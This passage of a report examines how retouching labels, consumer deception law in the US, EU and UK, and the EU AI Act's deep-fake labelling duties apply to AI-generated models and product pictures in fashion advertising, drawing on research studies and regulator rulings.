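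Since October 2017, France has required the label "Photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial photographs of models when software has made the figure slimmer or fuller. Smoothing skin or changing hair colour does not require the label. An advertiser that omits it risks a fine of 37,500 euros, which can rise to 30% of what it spent on the advertisement.

Norway's rule, in force since 1 July 2022, is broader. According to the Norwegian Consumer Authority, it covers all advertising in which retouching or other manipulation has changed a person's body shape, size or skin. The advertiser must add a standard round label with the words "retusjert person" (retouched person), and breaking the rule can lead to a fine. *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged* (Zubi, 2023) found no labels on influencers' posts seven months after the rule took effect. Zubi could not tell whether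 influencers had stopped editing their pictures or were hiding it.

The Norwegian wording is hard to apply to synthetic models. Picture A has no original body to alter, although the finished body may be less realistic than any retouched one. The rule fits picture B better, because one can check whether the replica's waist is narrower than the real model's. Picture C alters the garment, so it would need the label only if the software also changed the model's body or skin. Picture D contains no person, so it would not need the label. The French rule is also hard to apply to A, because it too is written for photographs of models whose figures someone has changed.

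### Do retouching labels protect viewers?

Labels mostly do not help. Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills reviewed 15 experiments in which women saw thin models with or without a disclaimer. The disclaimer made no difference to body dissatisfaction in 11 experiments, helped in three and made things worse in one, according to York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women* (2019). *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a systematic review and meta-analysis, also describes the findings of individual experiments as divergent. A 2022 review concluded that simple disclaimers do not reliably protect women's body satisfaction, as Dolan reports.

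The label's wording made some difference. A generic label disclosing that the image was altered usually had no effect. Labels that named the altered body part, or warned that the picture could harm the viewer, made women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies feel worse. Women with restrictive eating habits ate less after seeing a model with a warning than after seeing her without one.

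In one of the larger experiments, *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements* (2018), 340 female students looked at 15 fashion advertisements with thin, attractive models under one of five conditions, one of which had no label. The advertisements increased body dissatisfaction, and none of the label formats prevented the increase.

*Illegally beautiful* (Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that labels may help. In its experiment with 480 participants, disclosing that a picture had been retouched lowered trust and made people compare their bodies less with the one in the picture. This is encouraging if such comparison is what makes viewers feel worse about their bodies. But less comparison doesn't necessarily mean more satisfaction, and most of the experiments that measured satisfaction directly found no gain.

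One of several reasons researchers have proposed for the failures is that labels draw attention to the altered body part. A notice that the model's thighs are slimmer than in life gives the viewer a reason to look at them. Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013), in *Reality check*, tracked the eye movements of 60 women as they looked at fashion advertisements. The women noticed the labels, so the failures cannot all be due to people overlooking them. In the recordings, labels that named a body part directed the women's gaze to it, but total attention to particular body areas did not differ between the groups. The evidence for this explanation is therefore suggestive at best.

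Another explanation is that people can know an ideal is unreal and still want it. *Altered Images*, a review by researchers in psychology and philosophy, concludes that knowing an image has been altered does not make people less likely to aspire to the look, and that a label may even make them want it more. In Mills's version, the picture has already affected the viewer's idea of how she should look by the time she learns that it is false.

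Brooke Bennett, a body image researcher at Clemson University, adds in Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) that a woman may know a model is AI-generated but worry that other people don't, and that they will expect her to look like that too. In a survey for the beauty brand Dove, half of the Australian women felt pressure to change their appearance because of what they saw online, even when they knew that AI had made the image, according to Women's Agenda's *AI is hurting women's self-esteem. Dove is trying to change that*. Dove has built its marketing around this subject, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

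### Labels on people who do not exist

A "retouched" label means that a real woman exists but does not look quite like the picture, whereas a "not a real person" label means that the picture is no proof that anyone looks like that. According to Festinger's theory, the second label should help more, because an invented woman is a poor standard for a real woman to compare herself with.

However, viewers do not seem to choose whom they compare themselves with so rationally. Mia Perumal, a student who has recovered from an eating disorder, told the BBC that eating disorders "don't really listen to rationality", as SmarterArticles reports. Perumal had seen girls as young as 12 ask how to get the bodies of AI-generated women. A label might at least have kept them from looking for an exercise routine behind those bodies, which would be a benefit even if it didn't change how they felt.

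Most of the proposed reasons why retouching labels fail apply equally to AI labels. The viewer still sees the slim body, and other people may still admire it. The exception is the proposal that labels draw attention to the body part they name. "AI-generated" names no body part, so it is probably closer to the generic retouching labels, which were mostly useless, than to the specific ones, which did harm. *Filtering Trust* fits this expectation.

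If Bennett's explanation is right, putting a prominent label on every synthetic model might also have a benefit that such experiments would miss. A viewer could assume that her friends had seen the label too and would not judge her against an invented body. An experiment that informs one woman about ten pictures cannot create that shared knowledge, and neither would small print like that in the Guess advertisement.

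Norway's retouching label is also meant to reduce the use of retouched, idealised bodies, and an advertiser can avoid it by leaving the model's body alone. A label for synthetic models gives no such incentive. It applies equally to an average-sized synthetic woman and an impossibly thin one, and the advertiser can avoid it only by hiring a real person, who may be just as thin.

The label's wording could also matter. "AI-generated" discloses an image's origin, so it would be as accurate on H&M's replicas of real women as on the invented women in the Guess advertisement. Crolic (2025), in *How Disclosure of Synthetic Humans in Advertising Shapes Women's Self-Esteem*, designed a closer test, using clothing advertisements with a notice that the models "are not real people". Crolic hypothesizes that the notice will make women feel more objectified, meaning treated as a body to look at, and that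 this will lower their self-esteem.

Showing the unedited picture may work better than describing the edit. *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* tested 265 women with idealised posts, some beside a realistic version of the same content, and found that the pairs improved how the women felt about their bodies. In an earlier experiment that Dolan describes, young women who saw an enhanced Instagram photograph next to the original, with a disclaimer, were less inclined to adopt the thin ideal. An advertiser could print a photograph of the real model beside a digital replica, but a synthetic model has no original to show.

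## When does general advertising law treat an AI-made picture as misleading?

An AI-made picture is legally misleading when it gives ordinary buyers a false impression that is likely to affect what they buy. The United States, the EU and the UK word this test differently, but all three apply it to every advertisement, and none treats the use of AI as misleading in itself. The effects of synthetic models on body image mostly fall outside the test, since they don't depend on a false belief about the product.

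The most useful American cases are more than 50 years old and concern physical props. They help distinguish props an advertiser can use without disclosure from those that deceive, and the same distinction works well for generated pictures.

### Deception in US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act makes unfair or deceptive business practices unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception draws three elements from its earlier decisions:

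1. The seller makes a representation, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone actually believed it.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as children or people who are terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
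3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so a picture can mislead even if no accompanying text is false. If reasonable viewers could understand the advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. For example, one shopper might think a generated picture of a coat is only meant to set a mood, while another might think it shows how the coat actually looks. The second reading is reasonable, especially on a product page, so the seller has to make sure the picture shows the coat accurately.

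Sellers are not responsible for outlandish misunderstandings, and the FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration and subjective claims about how something looks or feels. A shop can call a dress gorgeous, but if its picture shows a knee-length dress as ankle-length, the difference is factual.

The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including express claims, implied claims the seller intended to make, and information about central characteristics such as a product's purpose, cost or performance. For other claims it may need evidence, such as a reliable survey or proof that products with the advertised feature cost more than similar products without it. The FTC would not need a survey to show that buyers care how trousers fit, but it is much less obvious that they care whether the model wearing them is a real person.

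### Sandpaper, soup and mashed potato

The leading case on props began with television commercials for Rapid Shave, a Colgate-Palmolive shaving cream. An announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturising power on tough, dry sandpaper, and a razor shaved the surface clean immediately after the cream was applied. Sandpaper of that kind needed to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved, and the commercial used plexiglass covered in sand instead. Real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on the television sets of the time.

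The commercials therefore misrepresented both the cream's speed and the surface being shaved. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer disputed that it had misrepresented the speed. The Court had to decide whether using plexiglass without telling viewers would be deceptive even if the cream could do everything the commercials showed.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the Supreme Court held that commercials for Rapid Shave were misleading. Chief Justice Warren explained that they made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had verified this, and that viewers were watching the experiment themselves. Even if the first two were true, the third was false, and it gave viewers a reason to buy the product besides Colgate's word.

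Colgate argued that buyers care only whether a product performs as advertised. The Court replied that the law had long protected other preferences too. For example, a seller cannot invent a celebrity's recommendation even if the product is good, or pass off reprocessed goods as new even if they work equally well. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in part, would have asked only whether the screen showed the product and its performance accurately, regardless of how the advertiser made the picture.

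The majority did not ban props, however. The appeals court had struggled to see how the shaving commercial differed from an ice-cream commercial that used mashed potato, which doesn't melt under studio lights. Warren answered that showing actors happily eating the potato would not breach the FTC's order, because the commercial wouldn't be offering the potato as proof of anything. It would become false evidence if the commercial invited viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture and full colour for themselves. Warren was describing the limits of one order, but his reasoning leaves ordinary props lawful.

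Five years later, the FTC considered a prop that improved the look of the product itself. Campbell Soup and its advertising agency had photographed bowls of soup with clear glass marbles at the bottom, which kept the vegetables and other solid ingredients from sinking and made the soup seem to contain more of them. The soup was real, and the FTC acknowledged in its 1970 decision that the advertisements contained no affirmative misstatement of fact, but it still called the practice a deception.

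Campbell settled without admitting a violation, so no court ruled on the marbles. The FTC's order barred the company from offering false proof of a product's features and from misrepresenting its soup's ingredients. Students Opposing Unfair Practices wanted Campbell to admit the deception in future advertisements, but the FTC decided it had more important uses for its resources.

An image generator can create the same effect as the marbles without anyone putting anything in the bowl. This may happen even if the advertiser doesn't ask for it, because the generator's training pictures probably include plenty of soup that stylists arranged for the camera. But a generated kitchen behind an accurate bowl of soup is much more like the actors' mashed potato, because it sets a scene and the buyer doesn't expect to receive the kitchen.

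### Misleading actions and omissions in the EU

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers advertising to consumers in every member state. Its standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

A seller commits a misleading action under Article 6 by giving false information, or by presenting a product in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer even if each stated fact is correct. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product's main characteristics, its price or the seller's identity. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to take a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a laptop promotion, that this includes the decision to enter a shop. By the same reasoning, a generated picture that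 draws a shopper to a product page could break the rule even if she never buys.

Article 7 covers misleading omissions. A seller must not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, hide it, or provide it unclearly or too late. The law allows for the limits of the medium, so a small banner can contain less than a product page. An advertisement that shows a product and its price in a way that enables people to buy must include the product's main characteristics, unless they are already apparent from the context.

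The directive allows ordinary advertising exaggerations, which nobody takes literally. That exception is unlikely to decide a court case about a picture that looks like a photograph of the goods. National courts and authorities can require a seller to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate.

The European Commission is working on a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 on subjects including manipulative web design and influencer marketing, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Advertisers have no duties under the act yet, because a proposal becomes law only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it. The EU AI Act is already law, but its separate test is whether certain images would falsely appear authentic,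 not whether they affect buying.

### The UK's statute and advertising code

Britain kept rules based on the EU directive when it left the EU, and restated them in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. These provisions took effect on 6 April 2025. Like the directive, they prohibit misleading actions and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, but their definition of a misleading action is more open-ended, covering false information about the product, the trader or "any other matter relevant to a transactional decision". The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce the Act without going to court first and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

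Most complaints about individual advertisements go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's own regulator. It applies codes written by a sister organisation, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP). The non-broadcast code, the CAP Code, prohibits misleading advertisements and requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims. The ASA can rule that an advertisement must not appear again, but it cannot issue fines.

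The codes apply equally to AI-made and conventional advertisements. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* notes a growing number of complaints involving AI-generated content, without giving a figure. Advertisers are also responsible for pictures they did not make themselves. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* cites a ruling against Stripe & Stare, whose advertisement came from Google's automated tools. The complaint concerned a sexualised image of a model, but the ASA's point about responsibility would also apply to a picture showing a dress with the wrong neckline.

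**WiggyDog.** In January 2026, a paid advertisement on Meta promoted a robotic toy puppy called Wuffy. Its videos showed a brown puppy climbing out of a toy box, licking someone's hand and wagging its tail. A voice-over in the character of a grandmother claimed the toy had completely fooled a neighbour who was a vet. Twenty-two people complained that the advertisement exaggerated how the toy looked and what it could do.

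The ASA upheld the complaints in its WiggyDog ruling, published on 25 March 2026. The seller, UAB CommerceCore, had withdrawn the advertisement and said it was reviewing its procedures, but it supplied no evidence that the toy looked or behaved like a real dog. The ASA said the footage appeared to show "real and/or AI-generated puppies". It did not need to decide which they were, because footage of real puppies would be just as misleading in an advertisement for a toy.

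AI probably made the advertisement cheaper to produce, and the case may not be isolated. STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled* describes an ITV News investigation, which found that buyers of other products promoted with elaborate AI videos had received items that looked very different.

Advertisements for the online shop Henry's Boots featured a cobbler named Henry who was closing his workshop after more than 30 years. They showed him at work, included an invented newspaper page about his farewell, and offered up to 80% off. In its ruling, the ASA said it understood that the images of the man were AI-generated and that Henry was not a real person. The ASA asked the shop to substantiate its claims and received no reply.

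On 9 April 2025 (Osborne Clarke, 2025), the ASA ruled against the shop on all four points. It had seen no evidence that Henry made the boots, that the shop was closing or that the promised lifetime guarantee existed. The website also quoted prices without giving the seller's address, which the code treats as a misleading omission. The AI-generated cobbler prompted the investigation, but the shop breached the code by making unproven claims about the boots and the sale. An unlabeled photograph of an actor at a workbench could have supported the same false story.

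**Charmfay Shop.** A less well-known ruling, closer to ordinary fashion retail, concerned Charmfay's ad for a men's "Viking knit" hoodie, which showed a model in a thick knitted jumper. A complainant said the garment was not knitwear and did not resemble the picture. According to Osborne Clarke (2026), the ASA did not examine the garment but upheld the complaint because the seller provided no evidence about it. The ruling came on the same day as WiggyDog. Nothing in Osborne Clarke's account suggests that AI made the picture.

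Charmfay implies that if someone complains about a generated picture, the shop has to show that it matches the garment. The picture is not evidence of that, so a shop that no longer photographs its clothes may have no proof. Keeping plain photographs of the real garment from the front and back, with its measurements, would be an inexpensive precaution.

All three cases show little about how the rules treat careful retailers. Two of the sellers never answered the ASA and the third offered no evidence, so the ASA did not have to decide how far a picture can differ from the product before it misleads.

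### Why a label does not cure a false picture

UK advertisers have no general duty to disclose their use of AI. In the ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, CAP recommends that they first ask whether people are likely to be misled if they don't know AI was used. If so, they should ask whether "the disclosure [is] clarifying the ad's message or contradicting it".

Labels often fail to stop a picture from being misleading. Under the CAP Code, small print can add information that people need to understand a claim, but it must not contradict the claim so far that they are likely to be misled (Taylor Wessing, 2024). Suppose a picture shows a jacket with a lining, and the real jacket has none. Small print that mentions the missing lining would contradict the picture, while an "AI-generated" label would give the buyer no reason to doubt the lining in particular.

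CAP gives the example of a cosmetics advertisement in which an AI-generated image exaggerates the product's effect. Disclosing the use of AI would not correct that false impression. But CAP thinks a label could help if it revealed that an influencer was AI-generated or that a deepfake was there for comic effect. In those cases, the label would correct the viewer's mistake about who or what they are looking at.

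Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading* applies the same reasoning to the toy puppy, concluding that an AI label would not have stopped the advertisement from being misleading because the toy still would not have looked or behaved as shown. The ASA did not have to rule on a label, so this is the law firm's interpretation, but it follows closely from CAP's advice.

US law is similar. The FTC's policy statement says that fine print may not correct a misleading picture or headline, because reasonable people often don't read the whole advertisement. It also says that a seller who uses deception to make the first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Offering a free return doesn't obviously excuse the deception either, since the buyer has already chosen the product because of the false picture.

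A more specific notice can work when it limits what shoppers take the picture to show. "Model generated with AI, dress photographed on a mannequin" would help shoppers understand which parts of the picture to rely on, if it were true and easy to see. A notice that the real dress is looser at the waist would be honest but odd, because the seller evidently knows what is wrong with the picture and could fix it.

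Parts of the industry have asked for more disclosure than the CAP Code requires. In 2023, two British trade bodies, one for advertisers and one for agencies, agreed that the use of AI should be transparent when it features prominently in an advertisement and is unlikely to be obvious. RPC's *CAP issues guidance on use of AI in ads* (2025) points out that this principle could be stricter than CAP's questions, because it does not depend on whether anyone is misled. An advertisement with an undisclosed synthetic model could therefore breach the voluntary principle and still comply with the code.

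### Testimonials from customers who do not exist

The ASA did not examine whether the grandmother in the WiggyDog advertisement existed. In the United States, that question alone could decide a case under the FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect on 21 October 2024 (FTC, 2024).

The rule defines a consumer testimonial as an advertising message that people are likely to believe reflects the opinions or experiences of someone who has used the product. Its text, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), prohibits a business from creating a testimonial that materially misrepresents any of the following:

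- that the person giving it exists
- that she used the product
- what her experience with it was

A business that only publishes such a testimonial is liable if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if the business knew it was breaking the rule. The rule is therefore a more serious threat than Section 5 alone, under which the FTC generally cannot obtain a fine for a first offence.

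Suppose a shop generates a video of a woman who holds up a pair of jeans and says they are the first to fit her since she had children, but no real customer ever said this. An "AI-generated" label in the corner would not normally make the video lawful. The rule on testimonials has no exception for labeled ones, and viewers could reasonably assume that the AI figure was presenting a real customer's words.

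FTC staff confirm in their published answers on the rule that there is no blanket ban on AI-generated avatars, and that the rule prohibits an avatar's testimonial only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. A shop could therefore have an avatar read out a real customer's honest opinion of the jeans.

An advertiser that shows an avatar in place of a real customer would have to choose the avatar carefully. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, showing someone other than the real endorser is deceptive if it misrepresents a material attribute of the endorser, according to the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations. If the customer wears a size 20 and the avatar looks like a size 8, her praise for a pair of jeans would mislead viewers, because the same style can fit a large woman and a slim woman very differently.

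A disclosure could take an invented speaker outside the rule only if it stopped people from believing that her words were based on a customer's experience. FTC staff note that actors in an obviously fictional drama are not giving testimonials. A cartoon-like spokeswoman who introduces herself as the shop's computer-generated assistant would probably be safe for the same reason, as long as what she says about the jeans is true.

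Using a celebrity's avatar to praise a product without permission also violates the rule if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity had given the testimonial. Even with permission, a testimonial can misrepresent the celebrity's experience, as when an actress lets her digital replica claim that she wears a coat every winter but she has never put it on.

The EU directive also bans submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product. This is on its list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that the false reviews or endorsements changed anyone's decision. The UK Act bans fake consumer reviews in a similar way.

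### The four test pictures

The answer is fairly clear under all three legal systems for most of the four test pictures. The table covers only advertisements in which nothing else is false.

| Test picture | Is it likely to be misleading? | Would the label "AI-generated" change this? |
|---|---|---|
| A: invented woman, accurate dress | Usually not | Rarely needed |
| B: digital replica, accurate dress | Only if it implies a false endorsement | Perhaps, if it corrects that impression |
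| C: real model, flattering generated garment | Yes, if the difference could affect buying | No |
| D: flattering generated product | Yes, if the difference could affect buying | No |

Picture D exaggerates the product that the buyer will receive, as Campbell's did by putting marbles in its soup, and nothing else in the picture can make up for that. A European authority could treat it as deceptive about the product's main characteristics, and the ASA could rule against it, as it did against Charmfay.

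Picture C breaks the same rules. Using a real model makes the picture more convincing but does not change the legal question. The difference between the picture and the garment has to be large enough to matter to a buyer, so an invented dart at the waist would probably count, but an extra crease in the sleeve would not. The seller's good faith is no defence to deception under Section 5, because the test concerns the effect on consumers. A shop that never compared the software's output with the garment is therefore in much the same position as one that deliberately made the garment look better.

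Fit is harder to judge than a missing lining because it varies from body to body. Reasonable shoppers know this, so one accurate picture on one body is unlikely to mislead. But if the software shows a shirt fitting equally comfortably on a range of bodies, the pictures together amount to a false claim about the product, and shoppers would plausibly rely on it when choosing a size.

Virtual try-on is even closer to the shaving-cream commercial. The retailer invites the shopper to see how a garment looks on her own body, so the picture serves as a demonstration. If the software draws a neutral fit on everyone, the picture doesn't show her how the garment would look on her. Google's warning that its try-on images do not indicate fit could clarify the tool's purpose, but only if shoppers see it before they rely on the picture. The warning would contradict a shop's advertising if the shop promoted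 the tool as a way to check fit.

Whether picture B is misleading depends on who the model is and what viewers conclude from her presence. Most people understand that a catalogue model wears what she is paid to wear, so replacing her with a replica changes little for the buyer. A film star is different because her appearance can suggest that she likes the brand. Under the eCFR text of the Endorsement Guides, whether something is an endorsement depends on what consumers are likely to believe, and a person's likeness can count as one. If the star has approved the campaign and it makes no claim about her experience, B is probably lawful. Without her approval, it could mislead buyers, as well as infringing her rights.

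Picture A is acceptable for the same reason as the mashed potato. The dress is accurate, and the woman is there to display it, much as a mannequin would. The advertiser can still make A misleading by adding words that present her as evidence. A caption such as "photographed on real customers" would be false, and so would a stated height and size that nobody used to make the picture. Both are express claims, which the FTC presumes to be material.

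### Can a model's unreality matter in itself?

The harder case is picture A with no caption. A shopper wrongly believes that the woman is real, but the dress is exactly as shown. If the shopper would not have bought the dress from a shop that uses synthetic models, she has a plausible complaint.

*Colgate-Palmolive* gives some support to a shopper who prefers to buy from companies that hire human models. The Court rejected the idea that only a product's own qualities can be material. It quoted an earlier decision that the public "is entitled to get what it chooses", even if it chooses out of caprice or ignorance, and her reason is more considered than caprice. The comparison with reprocessed goods also helps her, because the law protected those buyers' preference even though what they received was just as good as what they expected.

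This argument has two difficulties. First, the commercial before the Court expressly promised proof, whereas picture A contains no promise about the woman. A lawyer would have to argue that a realistic picture of a person implies that she exists. That inference is less reasonable for fashion advertising, which has used retouching and body doubles for decades, than for a news photograph. Second, if the picture makes no such claim, the shopper is complaining about an omission, and under the FTC's policy statement not every omission is deceptive, even when the missing information would benefit consumers.

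She would also need to show that the fact is material. The Getty Images research on disclosure is weak evidence of this, because people can want to know something that would not change what they buy. Better evidence would be an experiment in which shoppers see an accurately depicted dress on the same woman and buy it less often, or pay less for it, once they learn that the woman is synthetic.

The argument that an AI-generated model misleads shoppers is harder to make under the EU's rule on misleading actions, because the list in Article 6 does not obviously include whether a model exists. The rule on omissions is broader and covers any material information that the average consumer needs. It also treats information that EU law requires in advertising as material, so a lawyer might argue that a label required by the AI Act qualifies. The UK's phrase about any other matter relevant to a decision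 is broader than Article 6, but the shopper would still have to show that an average consumer would probably have decided differently.

An AI-made picture of a model is more likely to mislead when the model's body is part of the claim about the product. In an advertisement for face cream, smooth skin suggests what the cream can do, but an AI-generated model has never used it, so her skin is not evidence that it works. The same applies to glossy hair in a shampoo advertisement or a narrow waist in one for shapewear. An advertiser could fairly say that everyone expects models to have good skin when defending a lipstick campaign, but not when defending a close-up beside the words "after four weeks".

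Whether the person in a picture is real can also matter when the buyer is paying partly for a person's work, as with Henry's boots. Some people will pay more for handmade boots, so it matters whether there is a cobbler. Buyers rarely pay more because the model on a product page is real. This is why general advertising law usually permits picture A without a label, and why New York and California have passed separate statutes on synthetic performers.

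## Which advertising pictures must be labelled under the EU AI Act, and how?

General advertising law rarely requires an advertiser to disclose that a picture is AI-made. The EU AI Act requires disclosure for deep fakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning and includes some product pictures with nobody in them. Digital replicas of real models clearly need a label, but lawyers and trade bodies disagree about whether ordinary synthetic models need one.

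Article 50 of the Act contains the labelling duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain which pictures need a label, and its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (10 June 2026) describes the label. These are the main aids to interpreting Article 50, but neither is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

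### A mark from the provider and a label from the deployer

Article 50 gives separate duties to the companies that supply AI systems (providers) and the companies that use them (deployers). Article 50(2) requires providers to add a machine-readable mark to the system's output and give people a way to detect it. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose, with a visible label, that a deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated. If a shop uses Atelier Noir's online service to put a dress on a synthetic model, Atelier Noir must mark the file, and the shop must decide whether the picture needs a label.

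The provider's duty covers many more pictures because it applies to synthetic images in general, including ones that would not deceive anyone. RTR (2026), the Austrian media and telecoms regulator, listed product images among them in a presentation on the draft guidelines. The main exceptions are for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the original. According to the European Commission, cropping a photograph, correcting its colours slightly or removing dust spots does not require a mark, but replacing a face or altering the shape of a body does. If a picture goes through several stages of production, only the final version needs a mark.

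A deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark instead of a label, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. Article 50(5) also requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people no later than their first exposure to the picture. A sentence in a shop's terms of use or a notice under several layers of menus would fail this test. For machine-readable marks, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone checks a picture with a detection tool, and it applies the clarity requirement to the tool's result.

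A retailer has both duties if it builds its own image generator and uses it to make deep fakes for its shop. A company also becomes a provider if it modifies another firm's generator with new training data and puts it into service under its own name.

### Dates and older pictures

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection requirements. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

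Deployers received no extension, so from August to December a shop using an older generator had to label its deep fakes even if the software did not yet mark the files.

Deployers do not have to label deep fakes that they generated before 2 August. The European Commission says that the labelling duty applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest if it is published after that date, even if it was generated earlier, but it sets no such condition for pictures. A retailer that generated the pictures for its autumn catalogue in July could therefore apparently publish them in September without labels. The Commission encourages companies to label older deep fakes too, but does not expect them to audit whole archives or change packaging they have already printed.

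ZAW (2026), the federation of the German advertising industry, says the labelling duty applies to advertisements published from 2 August, except those that companies generated before that date. An advertiser relying on the exemption should record when it made each picture, since a shopper or an authority cannot tell from the page.

### The four criteria for a deep fake

The European Commission divides the definition in Article 3(60) of the Act into four criteria. A picture has to meet all of them:

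1. **Resemblance.** The picture must be very similar to its subject, though not identical. The deployer has to compare the two objectively, looking at characteristic features.
2. **Existence.** The subject must exist, or it must be plausible that it exists or once existed.
3. **Type of subject.** The picture must show persons, objects, places, entities or events. Persons include digital replicas and realistic AI-generated avatars, objects include consumer goods, and entities are animals and other living things.
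4. **False appearance.** The picture must falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns whether the picture is what it purports to be, including whether a real human being took part. Truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct.

An AI-made advertising picture can meet the last criterion either because it is inauthentic, as when the model never posed, or because it is untruthful, as when the real dress lacks the waist seam shown. Either is enough because the definition's wording is "authentic or truthful".

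The Commission reads "existing persons" to include realistic invented people, although most readers would take the phrase to mean people who are or once were alive. It reads the phrase broadly because Article 50(4) is meant to reduce deception, manipulation and fraud, and invented people can deceive too. Henry, the AI-generated cobbler in the British boot advertisements, did not depict a real person, but he could still persuade buyers that a craftsman had made their boots. On this reading, "existing" excludes only unrealistic subjects with no potential to mislead, such as dragons, people flying unaided and elephants driving cars.

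The test for a deep fake is objective, so a picture can be one even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone. The viewer forms the same false belief either way. A shop that does not compare the AI-generated picture with the actual garment could therefore publish a deep fake without knowing it.

The Commission tells deployers to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see a picture, including children, older people and those who know little about AI, instead of applying consumer law's average-consumer standard. If the picture would appear authentic to these more vulnerable viewers, it can be a deep fake even though most viewers would recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers do not have to consider people who see it only because somebody else passed it on. A picture on a subscriber-only page therefore has a narrower audience than one on an open website, which nearly anyone might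 visit.

The Commission also distinguishes this test from deception under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The definition does not require the false appearance to affect a purchase, so an AI-made picture can need a label even if that directive would allow it without one.

A photorealistic picture is more likely to be a deep fake, but it may fall outside the definition if its audience does not expect it to be authentic. In the Commission's film example, generated background scenery is unlikely to make a film falsely appear authentic, but fully AI-generated actors are likely to do so.

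### Flattering products and generated backgrounds

The Commission's examples are clearest on products. It treats an AI-generated product image in an advertisement or on packaging as a deep fake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, such as by making the product look "more appealing or with improved quality than in real life". Lewis Silkin's *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026) concludes that the rules will almost certainly cover images in which a product looks suspiciously better than the real one.

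A real product on a generated background, such as the car in the European Commission's example, is not a deep fake as long as the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the product. The Commission also expects several other uses of AI in product advertising to have only a minor effect on viewers, including colour correction, re-scaling, arranging existing products together and replacing a background for clearly aesthetic reasons.

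These exceptions apply only if the product stays the same. They would not cover a generated living room that makes a sofa look bigger, or colour correction that makes a lipstick look less like its real shade.

The Commission's example also refers to making a product appear "not identical to the real product". A trivial difference in a crease should not count, because the example begins with pictures that can mislead. Taken literally, the quoted phrase alone would cover almost every generated product picture, since no image generator reproduces every thread.

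The Commission confirms that labelling a deep fake does not make misleading advertising lawful, so a shop whose generated dress looks noticeably better than the real one should correct the picture, not just label it. The labelling duty matters mainly for pictures that advertising law would not treat as misleading, for example because they would mislead a child but not the average consumer, or because the difference would not affect anyone's decision to buy.

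Virtual try-on is harder to classify. The Commission mentions it only to say that, unlike chatbots, such tools are not interactive systems whose users must be told they are dealing with AI. The pictures they generate are still synthetic images, so the provider has to mark them. A shopper who uploads her own photograph to try on a coat knows that she never wore it, which suggests that the picture does not falsely appear authentic to her. But she may believe that it shows how the coat would fit. If it doesn't, the example about misleading product images seems to apply, and labelling the picture would be the cautious choice.

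### Does an ordinary catalogue model need a label?

The guidelines contain no example of a synthetic model who simply wears a garment on a product page. The nearest examples are a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product and a teleshopping-style video in which simulated people use a product. The European Commission treats both as deep fakes. Unlike a catalogue model, who only displays the clothes, these figures appear to try the product, so viewers could take their behaviour as evidence that it works.

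The rest of the guidelines nonetheless suggests that pictures of synthetic models need a label. A synthetic model is a realistic human figure who could plausibly exist, and the Commission counts "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas" as persons. It also judges authenticity partly by whether real human beings were involved, and a shopper who sees a convincing picture of a woman in a dress will usually assume that a real woman wore it. In the film example, AI-generated actors can falsely appear authentic even though the audience knows the story is invented, so a model on a product page surely can too.

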